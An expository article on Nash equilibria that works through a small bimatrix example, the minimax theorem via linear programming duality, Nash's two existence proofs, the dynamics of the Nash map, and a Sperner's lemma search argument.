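# Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum games: why one always exists and how hard it is to compute

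## What an equilibrium is and how to check one

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player at which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Economists use equilibria to predict how people with partly conflicting interests will behave. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. The proof offers no practical way to find one. A fast method exists for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but nobody has found one for games in general.

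In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argue that if the fastest computers cannot find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, it makes little sense to expect real players to reach one. Their argument is about the hardest games of a given size, though, and a particular game may be easy to solve.

### Games as tables of payoffs

A finite game consists of a finite number of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff (a number) for each player at every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without consulting each other. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the chosen cell holds both payoffs. Here is a small example, with the row player's payoff first.

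| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

Such a game is called a bimatrix game because its table combines two matrices, one for each player. The row player's matrix is A = [3 3; 2 5; 0 6] and the column player's is B = [3 2; 2 6; 3 1], with semicolons separating the rows.

In a zero-sum game, the two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so B = −A. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. A game whose cells all add up to some other fixed number is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting that number from one player's payoffs makes the sums zero without changing either player's incentives. In the table above, the sums range from 3 (row 3, column 1) to 11 (row 2, column 2), and both players prefer row 2, column 2 to row 1, column 1. Their interests are partly aligned and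 partly opposed, as is usual in a nonzero-sum game.

### Mixed strategies and best responses

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The row player's mixed strategy is a list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, and the column player's is a similar list y = (y₁, y₂). Playing a single action for certain is the special case where one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions played with positive probability, so the support of (4/5, 1/5, 0) is rows 1 and 2.

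When players randomise, they compare strategies by expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all cells, weighted by how likely each cell is. Suppose the column player uses y = (2/3, 1/3). Row 2 then gives the row player 2 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 3. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others play. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

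The cell at row 2, column 2 fails this test, even though its payoffs have the largest total. The column player gets 6 there and has no reason to switch, but the row player can get 6 instead of 5 by moving to row 3. Three pairs of strategies pass the test.

| Equilibrium | Row player's x | Column player's y | Payoffs (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 3, 3 |
| Upper mixed | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 3, 14/5 |
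| Lower mixed | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 4, 8/3 |

The same game is the worked example in the documentation of QuantEcon's *vertex_enumeration*, a software routine that lists the equilibria of two-player games. It returns exactly these three. The list is complete because the payoffs have none of the coincidental ties, called degeneracy, that could make the routine miss equilibria.

The last column of the table shows a difference from zero-sum games. Nash pointed out that each player gets the same expected payoff at every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but that this may not hold in other games. It doesn't hold in this one, since the row player does best at the lower mixed equilibrium and the column player does best at the pure one.

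### The support condition

A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action in its support is a best response. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) states this as a criterion for equilibrium. It lets us check an equilibrium by comparing the payoffs of each player's actions, without testing the infinitely many mixed strategies the player could switch to.

To prove it, hold the column player's strategy fixed. Each row i then has a definite expected payoff uᵢ. Let M be the largest of these. Because the probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ add up to 1, the row player's expected payoff from mixing is

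x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + x₃u₃ = M − [x₁(M − u₁) + x₂(M − u₂) + x₃(M − u₃)].

No term in the square brackets can be negative, since M is at least as large as every uᵢ and probabilities are never negative. So no mixture earns more than M. A mixture earns exactly M only if every term in the brackets is zero, which requires uᵢ = M for each row with positive probability. The argument works for any number of actions, and also for any number of players, because a player's expected payoff is always a weighted average of this kind once everyone else's strategies are fixed.

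Now take the upper mixed equilibrium, x = (4/5, 1/5, 0) and y = (2/3, 1/3). Against y, the three rows earn:

- row 1: 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3
- row 2: 2 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 3
- row 3: 0 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 2

The highest figure is 3, and both rows in the support of x reach it. Against x, the two columns earn:

- column 1: 3 × 4/5 + 2 × 1/5 + 3 × 0 = 14/5
- column 2: 2 × 4/5 + 6 × 1/5 + 1 × 0 = 14/5

They tie, so any mixture of them is a best response, y included. The pair is an equilibrium.

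The row player's probability of 4/5 comes from the column player's payoffs. The row player would earn 3 from row 1, row 2 or any mix of the two, so the row player's own payoffs don't single out 4/5. In an equilibrium, one player's probabilities equalise the expected payoffs of the actions that the other player uses (von Stengel 2002, *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*). If the row player puts probability p on row 1 and the rest on row 2, column 1 gives the column player 3p + 2(1 − p) and column 2 gives 2p + 6(1 − p), and these are equal only at p = 4/5.

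Equal payoffs across the support do not guarantee an equilibrium, because an action outside the support may earn more. Against y = (1/2, 1/2), rows 1 and 3 both earn 3, but row 2 earns 3.5. A row player who mixes rows 1 and 3 would gain by switching to row 2, so that mix and y do not form an equilibrium.

### Regret, and profiles that fail

The quantity in square brackets in the proof is called the player's regret, which is how much the player could gain by switching alone to a best response. A choice of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. Otherwise, the regrets measure how badly it fails to be one.

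Suppose both players randomise evenly, with x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and y = (1/2, 1/2). The row player's expected payoffs from the three rows are 3, 7/2 and 3, which average 19/6. Always playing row 2 would raise this to 7/2, so the row player's regret is 1/3. The column player's expected payoffs from the two columns are 8/3 and 3, which average 17/6, so the column player's regret is 1/6.

A less obvious failure comes from combining strategies that belong to different equilibria. Suppose the row player takes (4/5, 1/5, 0) from the upper mixed equilibrium and the column player takes (1/3, 2/3) from the lower mixed one. The column player has no regret, since both columns still give 14/5. But the rows now give 3, 4 and 4, so the row player expects only 3.2. That is a regret of 0.8, worse than for blind randomising. In this game, whether a strategy is part of an equilibrium depends on the strategy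 it is paired with.

Regret can also be used to define an approximate equilibrium. A choice of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε. We usually scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 first, because multiplying all payoffs by ten would multiply every regret by ten. In the example, we can do this by dividing the payoffs by 6. The even randomisation then has regrets of 1/18 and 1/36, so it is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1/18, or about 0.056.

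Some authors use the same name for a stricter requirement. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) defines an ε-Nash equilibrium as one where every action in a player's support comes within ε of the best available action, a condition usually called "well-supported". The two conditions can differ widely. Suppose the column player chooses column 1, and the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.99 and row 3 with probability 0.01. On the scaled payoffs, the row player's regret is only 0.005 because row 3 is rarely played, but row 3 falls short of row 1 by 0.5. The stricter condition always implies the looser one, since regret is the probability-weighted average of these shortfalls. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe the looser version in their main text but write the stricter one in their formulas, so anyone comparing theorems has to check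 which version each theorem uses.

### Checking is quick, finding may not be

Computing both regrets in the example takes 17 multiplications and a few comparisons. Six of the multiplications are for the rows' expected payoffs, six are for the columns', and five are for averaging those payoffs with the players' own probabilities. A game with m rows and n columns takes 2mn + m + n multiplications. With a thousand actions for each player, that is about two million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

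A method runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. In theoretical computer science, "fast" usually means polynomial time. NP is the class of search problems for which a computer can check any proposed answer in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP also has a polynomial-time method for *finding* an answer, and it is still open as of December 2026.

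An equilibrium can be checked quickly only if it is short enough to write down. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), state that a two-player (bimatrix) game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, with a number of digits that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. A three-player game may have no such equilibrium. Nash analyzed a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium includes the probability (21 − √321)/10, roughly 0.308, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction of whole numbers. For three or more players, the usual computational task is therefore to find an ε-equilibrium, with ε given along with the game.

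Nash's theorem is that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The theorem would be false if players couldn't randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever pair of definite actions the players choose, at least one of them would want to switch.

Nash's proof supplies no efficient procedure for finding an equilibrium, meaning one that runs in polynomial time. Slow exhaustive procedures do exist, so the common remark that the theorem "gives no method" is too strong if taken literally. In a two-player game, one can go through every pair of supports and test whether some choice of probabilities on them satisfies the support condition. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. A game with thirty actions a side has more than 10¹⁸, and a computer testing a million pairs a second would need over thirty thousand years to try them all. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou reported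 in 2009 that every algorithm proposed for games beyond the zero-sum case either needed exponential time on its worst inputs or had a running time that nobody had been able to determine. After solving the little poker game by hand, Nash remarked that anything much more complex might be feasible only with approximate methods of computation.

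## Zero-sum games, where the theorem comes with a method

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can find an equilibrium strategy by solving one linear program, without searching through pairs of supports. Ordinary software can solve linear programs even with thousands of unknowns. The method rests on what is now called the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), 22 years before Nash's theorem. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that von Neumann did not yet think of it as a theorem about linear inequalities. The link to linear programming came in October 1947, when George Dantzig described his new ideas on the subject to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality.

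### What each player can guarantee

Take a small zero-sum game in which each number is what the column player pays the row player.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the row player must announce a mixed strategy x = (x₁, x₂) before the column player chooses. The column player then loses 3x₁ − 2x₂ on average by playing column 1 and −x₁ + x₂ by playing column 2. The column player will pick the column with the smaller loss, since mixing the two cannot reduce it further. So x guarantees the row player the smaller of the two amounts. Always playing row 1 guarantees −1, always playing row 2 guarantees −2, and an even mix guarantees 0.

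The best guarantee is the solution of this problem:

maximise u subject to 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ u, −x₁ + x₂ ≥ u, x₁ + x₂ = 1, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program because the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns x₁, x₂ and u. Substituting x₂ = 1 − x₁ turns the two figures into 5x₁ − 2 and 1 − 2x₁. The first rises with x₁ and the second falls, so the smaller of them is largest where they meet, at x₁ = 3/7. The row player should play (3/7, 4/7), which guarantees 1/7.

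The column player wants the lowest possible cap on what the row player can win:

minimise v subject to 3y₁ − y₂ ≤ v, −2y₁ + y₂ ≤ v, y₁ + y₂ = 1, and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

The row player's expected payoffs from the two rows are now 4y₁ − 1 and 1 − 3y₁, which are equal when y₁ = 2/7. The column player should play (2/7, 5/7), which gives the row player 1/7 on average from either row.

Both programs give 1/7. The minimax theorem is that the two answers agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If xᵀAy stands for the row player's expected payoff (the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all cells), then

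max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

The row player announces a strategy first on the left side, and the column player does on the right. Going first is never an advantage, so the left side is at most the right side. By the theorem, going first is not a disadvantage either, as long as the players may randomise, so the two sides are equal. This common number is called the value of the game. A security strategy is one that gives a player the best possible guaranteed payoff.

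### The theorem from linear programming duality

For a game with any number of rows and columns, the two programs are:

- **Row player:** maximise u subject to (xᵀA)ⱼ ≥ u for every column j, with x a mixed strategy.
- **Column player:** minimise v subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i, with y a mixed strategy.

Here (xᵀA)ⱼ is the row player's expected payoff from x when the column player picks column j, and (Ay)ᵢ is the expected payoff from row i against y.

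Each program bounds the other's value. In the small game, multiplying the row player's first constraint by 2/7 and the second by 5/7, then adding them, gives a left side of (6/7 − 5/7)x₁ + (−4/7 + 5/7)x₂. This equals (x₁ + x₂)/7, or 1/7, since the probabilities sum to 1. The right side is u. So u ≤ 1/7 for every x, and the row player cannot improve on the guarantee of 1/7. The multipliers 2/7 and 5/7 are the column player's optimal probabilities.

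Any mixed strategy y could serve as the multipliers. The same addition gives u ≤ xᵀAy, and xᵀAy is at most the largest (Ay)ᵢ. Finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound therefore means solving the column player's program, which makes that program the *dual* of the row player's. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, a program and its dual have equal optimal values whenever each has a solution that meets its constraints. Ours do, since any x satisfies the constraints if u is low enough, and any y does if v is high enough. So the largest u equals the smallest v, which is the minimax theorem.

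That derivation relies on strong duality. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) also reproduces a short proof by Loomis that instead uses induction on the size of the game. Let u be the row player's best guarantee, achieved by x, and let v be the column player's best cap, achieved by y. We know u ≤ v. If every row earns exactly v against y and every column yields exactly u against x, then xᵀAy equals both, so u = v. Otherwise, some row earns less than v against y or some column yields more than u against x. The two cases are symmetric, so we consider the first and delete that row. By induction the smaller game has a value w, and w ≤ u because the row player has lost an option.

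Now suppose w were less than v. The column player could mix a little of an optimal strategy for the smaller game into y. Every remaining row's payoff would then be below v, and the deleted row's payoff, already below v, would stay there if the amount mixed in were small enough. This contradicts the fact that v is the lowest possible cap. So w = v, and since w ≤ u ≤ v, all three are equal.

### Why this case is easy

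Security strategies would be of limited interest here if they were not equilibrium strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game they are. If x guarantees the value and y caps the row player at the value, then the payoff from playing them together is exactly the value, and neither player can gain by switching. Conversely, take any equilibrium (x, y) and let w be its payoff to the row player. The column player cannot push the payoff below w against x, so x guarantees w. The row player cannot get more than w against y, so y caps the payoff at w. No guarantee can exceed a cap, so w must be the value and both strategies must be security strategies. (Nash's theorem thus implies the minimax theorem, though it does not bring the linear programs with it.)

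It follows that every equilibrium has the same payoffs, and that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The row player can therefore find an optimal strategy by solving one linear program, without solving the column player's program or knowing which optimal strategy the column player has chosen.

All this depends on there being two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has no influence on the others and whose payoff is minus the sum of theirs. This new game is as hard to solve as the original. However, some zero-sum games with many players on a network are still easy to solve.

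Algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time have existed since the late 1970s, but the number of arithmetic steps they take depends on how many digits the payoffs have, as well as on the numbers of rows and columns. In November 2026 OpenAI published a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the digits. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI settled the other, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in the same week. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the conjecture is false. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the set of feasible solutions. Some of these sets have corners so far apart that no rule for choosing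 the next corner can keep the number of steps polynomial in every case.

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and then the choice of algorithm decides which one the user gets. Add a third row to the small game that pays 1/7 in both columns. The row player can now play (3/7, 4/7, 0), or always row 3, or any blend of these, and the guarantee is 1/7 each time. A simplex solver returns one of the two ends. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, generated 180 random games on this pattern, with one to three "safe" rows, and compared two solvers of the kind used for poker and similar games:

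- **R-NaD**, which keeps its strategy close to a reference strategy that it updates as it goes, returned the most evenly spread equilibrium strategy in all 162 games that both solvers finished. In the enlarged game above, that would be about (0.28, 0.38, 0.34).
- **CFR⁺**, which returns an average of the strategies it has tried, gave a less even one in 94% of the games.

Longer runs do not seem to bring the answer closer to the evenly spread one. When Leal raised the number of CFR⁺ iterations on one game from 2,000 to 200,000, the answer moved further away. The answer R-NaD reaches depends on where it starts, and Leal conjectures a general rule for this.

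Against a perfect opponent, the choice of equilibrium makes no difference, because all the equilibria have the same value. Against opponents who fold or call too often in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the payoffs of the two solvers' strategies differed by at most 0.018 a hand. That is about a third of the size of the game's value to the first player, which is −1/18, or about −0.056.

### Linear programs as games

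Dantzig showed in 1951 that one can also turn a linear program into a zero-sum game. Suppose the program is to maximise cᵀz subject to Mz ≤ b and z ≥ 0. Its dual is to minimise bᵀw subject to Mᵀw ≥ c and w ≥ 0. Dantzig's game has the payoff matrix [0 M −b; −Mᵀ 0 c; bᵀ −cᵀ 0]. The two players are in identical positions, so the value is 0. An optimal strategy is a probability vector (w, z, t), where t is a single number. If t is positive, then z/t solves the program and w/t solves its dual.

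But t is sometimes zero, and then the answer may be useless. Von Stengel gives the example of maximising z₂ subject to z₂ ≤ 1, with a second variable z₁ that appears only in z₁ ≥ 0. Dantzig's game for this program is as follows.

| | w | z₁ | z₂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **z₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **z₂** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **t** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with an extra action, z₁, that ties with everything. Playing w, z₂ and t with probability 1/3 each is optimal, and dividing by t gives the correct value, z₂ = 1. But always playing z₁ is also optimal, so a solver may return that strategy, which gives no information about the linear program.

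Dantzig pointed out the gap himself, but according to Brooks and Reny, most people considered the equivalence settled until 2013. Brooks and Reny later closed the gap with a game of their own. The usual textbook proof that the minimax theorem implies duality used Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities that proves duality directly, so the proof didn't need the game. Adler's *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games* (2010, journal version 2013) gave two repairs. One caps the sum of the variables at a number too large to affect whether a solution exists. The other solves a series of games, at most one per variable, and uses each uninformative answer to eliminate variables before solving the next game.

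Von Stengel closes the gap by adding one row to Dantzig's game, with a 1 in every column except the last, where it has a large negative number. In the example, this row has a payoff of 1 against z₁, so always playing z₁ is no longer optimal for the column player, who must give t some probability. If the program has no optimal solution, the row player's optimal strategy in the enlarged game proves it. Solving two-player zero-sum games is therefore exactly as hard as linear programming.

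### The same steps in a nonzero-sum game

The running example has A = [3 3; 2 5; 0 6] for the row player and B = [3 2; 2 6; 3 1] for the column player. Each player can still compute a security strategy from their own matrix. The row player's is row 1, which gives 3 in both columns. No other strategy guarantees as much, because the row player's highest payoff in column 1 is 3, and only row 1 gives it. If the column player puts probability q on column 1, their expected payoffs against the three rows are 2 + q, 6 − 4q and 1 + 2q. The smallest of these is largest at q = 5/6, where rows 2 and 3 both give 8/3. The column player's security strategy is therefore (5/6, 1/6), which guarantees 8/3.

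These two strategies do not form an equilibrium. Against row 1, the column player expects 17/6 but could get 3 by always playing column 1, a regret of 1/6. The column player puts probability on column 2 to guard against row 2, but a self-interested row player would not play row 2, which earns 5/2 against (5/6, 1/6) while row 1 earns 3. Guarding against the worst case makes sense in a zero-sum game because the worst case for one player is exactly what the other player wants.

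The game also has no single value, since its three equilibria have payoffs (3, 3), (3, 14/5) and (4, 8/3). The guarantees of 3 and 8/3 are only lower bounds on these payoffs, because a player who got less at an equilibrium could switch to the security strategy. An equilibrium strategy can also yield less than the player's guarantee if the opponent deviates. At the third equilibrium, the row player expects 4 from (0, 1/3, 2/3), but this strategy yields only 2/3 if the column player chooses column 1.

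Pairing a row strategy from one equilibrium with a column strategy from another also need not give an equilibrium. The table below pairs each row strategy from the three equilibria with each column strategy, and lists the row player's regret followed by the column player's.

| | y = (1, 0) | y = (2/3, 1/3) | y = (1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = (1, 0, 0)** | 0, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1, 2/3 |
| **x = (4/5, 1/5, 0)** | 1/5, 0 | 0, 0 | 4/5, 0 |
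| **x = (0, 1/3, 2/3)** | 7/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the diagonal entries are zero here, whereas every entry would be zero in a zero-sum game. Two players can therefore each compute an equilibrium correctly and still end up far from any equilibrium if they compute different ones.

### Where the linear program breaks

The failure has a precise algebraic source. Let r be an upper bound on what the row player could earn from any row against y, and s an upper bound on what the column player could earn from any column against x:

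(Ay)ᵢ ≤ r for every row i, and (xᵀB)ⱼ ≤ s for every column j.

These constraints are linear. The row player actually earns xᵀAy and the column player xᵀBy, so the two shortfalls add up to

r + s − xᵀ(A + B)y.

This total is never negative, and it can be zero only if neither player has any regret. An equilibrium is therefore a choice of x, y, r and s that brings it down to zero. Mangasarian and Stone (1964), in *Two-person nonzero-sum games and quadratic programming*, characterised equilibria by a program of this kind, with linear constraints and a quadratic objective. In the running example, the last term is

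xᵀ(A + B)y = 6x₁y₁ + 5x₁y₂ + 4x₂y₁ + 11x₂y₂ + 3x₃y₁ + 7x₃y₂.

Every term in it multiplies one of the row player's unknowns by one of the column player's, which a linear program does not allow. In a zero-sum game, A + B is the zero matrix, so all the products cancel and only r + s is left. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) makes the same observation about the quadratic program. Since r depends only on y and s only on x, the problem splits into the two separate programs from the start of this section, with v = r and u = −s.

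Suppose we drop the products in the running example anyway and minimise r + s. The minimum is 3 + 8/3, reached with x = (0, 1/3, 2/3) and any y that gives column 2 a probability of at most 1/3. None of these pairs is an equilibrium, and with y = (1, 0) the row player's regret is 7/3. Here x only limits the column player to 8/3, and y only limits the row player to 3. Limiting the opponent's payoff is the same as raising one's own when payoffs sum to zero, but in other games it can lower one's own payoff.

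No linear program in x and y can have exactly the equilibria as its solutions, because the solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so the midpoint of any two solutions is also a solution. The midpoint of the pure and upper mixed equilibria is x = (9/10, 1/10, 0) and y = (5/6, 1/6). It is not an equilibrium, since the row player has a regret of 1/20 and the column player has a regret of 1/12. This does not rule out a fast method for finding one equilibrium, by linear programming or otherwise, and Nash's theorem guarantees only that at least one exists.

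## What Nash proved and why the proof is not a procedure

Outside zero-sum games, linear programming no longer yields an equilibrium, so Nash needed another way to prove that one exists. He published two proofs. Each defines a map on profiles, where a profile is a choice of strategy for every player. The equilibria are exactly the map's fixed points, the profiles it leaves unchanged. A theorem from topology guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it does not show how to find one, and applying the map repeatedly does not reliably lead to one.

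### The 1950 proof, from Kakutani's theorem

In the 1950 note, which takes up about a page, Nash says that profile Q *counters* profile P if each player's strategy in Q is a best response to the other players' strategies in P. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

A profile may have many counters. In the running example, let q be the probability of column 1. The row player's best response is row 3 if q is below 1/3, row 2 if q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and row 1 if q is above 2/3. At q = 2/3, rows 1 and 2 tie, and every mixture of them is a best response. The best response jumps from row 2 to row 1 as q passes 2/3, so theorems about continuous functions do not apply to it.

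Kakutani had proved a theorem in 1941 that covers such jumps, and Nash credited David Gale with the suggestion to use it. Take a closed, bounded, convex set, and assign to each of its points a nonempty subset of the same set. If all these subsets are convex and the assignment has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own subset. Countering meets the conditions:

- Every profile has a counter, because each player has finitely many actions and at least one of them is best.
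- The counters of a profile form a convex set, because a mixture of two best responses is again a best response.
- The graph is closed. Suppose profiles P₁, P₂, … approach P, their counters Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and Q does not counter P. Then some player has a strategy that beats the one in Q against P. Payoffs vary continuously, so it would also beat the player's strategy in Qₙ against Pₙ once n is large, which is impossible.

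A profile that belongs to its own set of counters is an equilibrium, which completes the proof. The proof needs mixed strategies to satisfy the convexity condition. If the players could only choose single actions, the row player's best responses at q = 2/3 would be two separate points with nothing between them.

### The 1951 proof, from Brouwer's theorem

In the 1951 paper, Nash replaced Kakutani's theorem with Brouwer's, which is older and simpler, and he considered the change a great improvement. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. The profiles of a finite game form such a set. In the running example, the row player's strategies fill a triangle and the column player's fill a line segment, so the profiles form a prism.

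To use the theorem, Nash needed a continuous function in place of the jumping best response. For a profile s, let uᵢ(s) be player i's expected payoff, and let uᵢ(a, s) be what player i would expect after switching to action a while the others stay put. Define the gain of action a as

gᵢₐ = max(0, uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(s)),

and let Gᵢ be the sum of player i's gains over all actions. If sᵢₐ is the current probability of action a, Nash's map changes it to

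s′ᵢₐ = (sᵢₐ + gᵢₐ) / (1 + Gᵢ).

The map raises each action's probability by its gain, then rescales the results to total 1. These new probabilities are nonnegative, so they form a mixed strategy. They also vary continuously with s, since expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and the denominator is never below 1. By Brouwer's theorem, the map has a fixed point.

We still need to prove that the fixed points are the equilibria. Every equilibrium is a fixed point, because no action has a positive gain at an equilibrium, so the map changes nothing.

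Conversely, suppose s is a fixed point. Player i's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions that i plays with positive probability, so at least one of these actions, a, earns no more than the average. Its gain is zero, so its new probability is sᵢₐ/(1 + Gᵢ). But the map leaves sᵢₐ unchanged, and sᵢₐ is positive, so Gᵢ is zero. Therefore none of player i's actions earns more than the current strategy, and neither does any mixture of them. Since this holds for every player, s is an equilibrium.

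The step that picks out a below-average action rules out the possibility that a player with several positive gains keeps the same probabilities after rescaling. Some action in the support always has zero gain, and rescaling shrinks its probability unless all the gains are zero.

For an example, start from uniform play in the running game, x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and y = (1/2, 1/2). Only row 2 earns more than the row player's average, so it alone has a gain, equal to the regret of 1/3 found earlier. The map turns x into

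(1/3, 1/3 + 1/3, 1/3) / (4/3) = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

Likewise, only column 2 has a gain. It equals the column player's regret of 1/6, so y becomes (1/2, 2/3) / (7/6) = (3/7, 4/7).

### Repeating the map

Although both players moved towards actions that were doing better, the step above gives little reason to expect that applying the map repeatedly would lead to an equilibrium. The row player's regret falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but the column player's rises from 1/6 to 15/28 because the row player's shift towards row 2 makes column 2 much more attractive.

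Repeating the map can be slow even when it converges to an equilibrium. Suppose the column player always plays column 1, while the row player plays row 1 with probability 1 − d and row 2 with probability d, where d is at most 1/5. Column 1 is then a best response, so the column player's strategy does not change. The row player's expected payoff is 3 − d, and only row 1 has a gain, equal to d. The map therefore turns d into d/(1 + d). Starting from 1/5, d becomes 1/6, then 1/7, then 1/8. The profiles approach the pure equilibrium, but d takes 995 steps to reach 1/1000, and each further decimal place takes about ten times as long as the last.

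In other games, such as matching pennies, repetition leads away from the equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2. Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of heads, and start from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5.

| Step | p | q | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) |
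|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.417 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.181 |

To see what happens close to the equilibrium, write p = 1/2 + a and q = 1/2 + b, with a and b small. Heads earns the row player 2b and tails earns −2b. The current strategy earns 4ab, which is negligible beside 2b. If b is positive, heads has a gain of about 2b, so

p′ ≈ (1/2 + a + 2b) / (1 + 2b) ≈ 1/2 + a + b.

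If b is negative, tails has the gain, and the result is the same to first order. The column player wants the coins to differ, so the sign of the other player's deviation is reversed: q′ ≈ 1/2 + b − a. One step therefore multiplies the vector (a, b) by the matrix [1 1; −1 1]. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(a + b)² + (b − a)² = 2(a² + b²).

Each step multiplies the distance by √2, or about 1.41, and rotates the profile by 45 degrees around the equilibrium. The distances in the table grow more slowly because they start at 0.1, where the neglected terms matter. A profile that starts a millionth away from the equilibrium would be about a hundredth away after 27 steps. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game that a linear program solves easily, so the difficulty comes from the map.

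Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, showed that two-player games with two actions each behave in one of three ways when the map is applied repeatedly. Kitchens, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, describe the behaviour as trivial when a player has a dominant action (one that is best whatever the other player does), as in the prisoner's dilemma. They call the class that includes matching pennies elliptic. In the remaining class, hyperbolic, the map moves profiles toward the equilibrium along some directions and away from it along others. One example is the game in which both players win 1 when the coins match and both lose 1 when they differ. The matrix at the even mixture is then [1 1; 1 1], which doubles a deviation with a = b and cancels one with a = −b. Almost all profiles that start nearby move away from the mixed equilibrium,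 though the players can still end up at one of the game's pure equilibria.

### Brouwer's theorem as a search

One proof of Brouwer's theorem looks much more like a search procedure. In *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown derive the theorem from Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured triangles.

Let f be a continuous function from a triangle to itself. We describe each point by three nonnegative coordinates that add up to 1, like the row player's mixed strategies in the running example. We cut the triangle into small triangular cells and colour each corner of each cell 1, 2 or 3. A point may have colour i if its i-th coordinate is positive and f does not increase that coordinate. At least one colour is always available, since otherwise f would increase every positive coordinate and the total would exceed 1.

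The rule gives the three corners of the big triangle different colours and limits the colours along its sides. On the side between corners 1 and 2, the third coordinate is zero, so only colours 1 and 2 appear. Likewise, only colours 1 and 3 appear on the side between corners 1 and 3, and only colours 2 and 3 on the side between corners 2 and 3.

Sperner's lemma is that some cell has all three colours. To prove it, call an edge of a cell a door if its ends have colours 1 and 2. The colours along the side from corner 1 to corner 2 start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times, and this side has an odd number of doors. The other sides have none.

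A walk enters the triangle through one of the outer doors. If the remaining corner of the first cell has colour 3, the search is over. Otherwise that corner has colour 1 or 2, and the cell has exactly one other door. The walk leaves through that door and follows the same rule in the next cell. It cannot return to a cell, because no cell has more than two doors and the walk has already used both. It must therefore end, either in a three-coloured cell or by leaving the triangle through another door on the side where it entered. Each walk that leaves the triangle pairs two outer doors. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a three-coloured cell.

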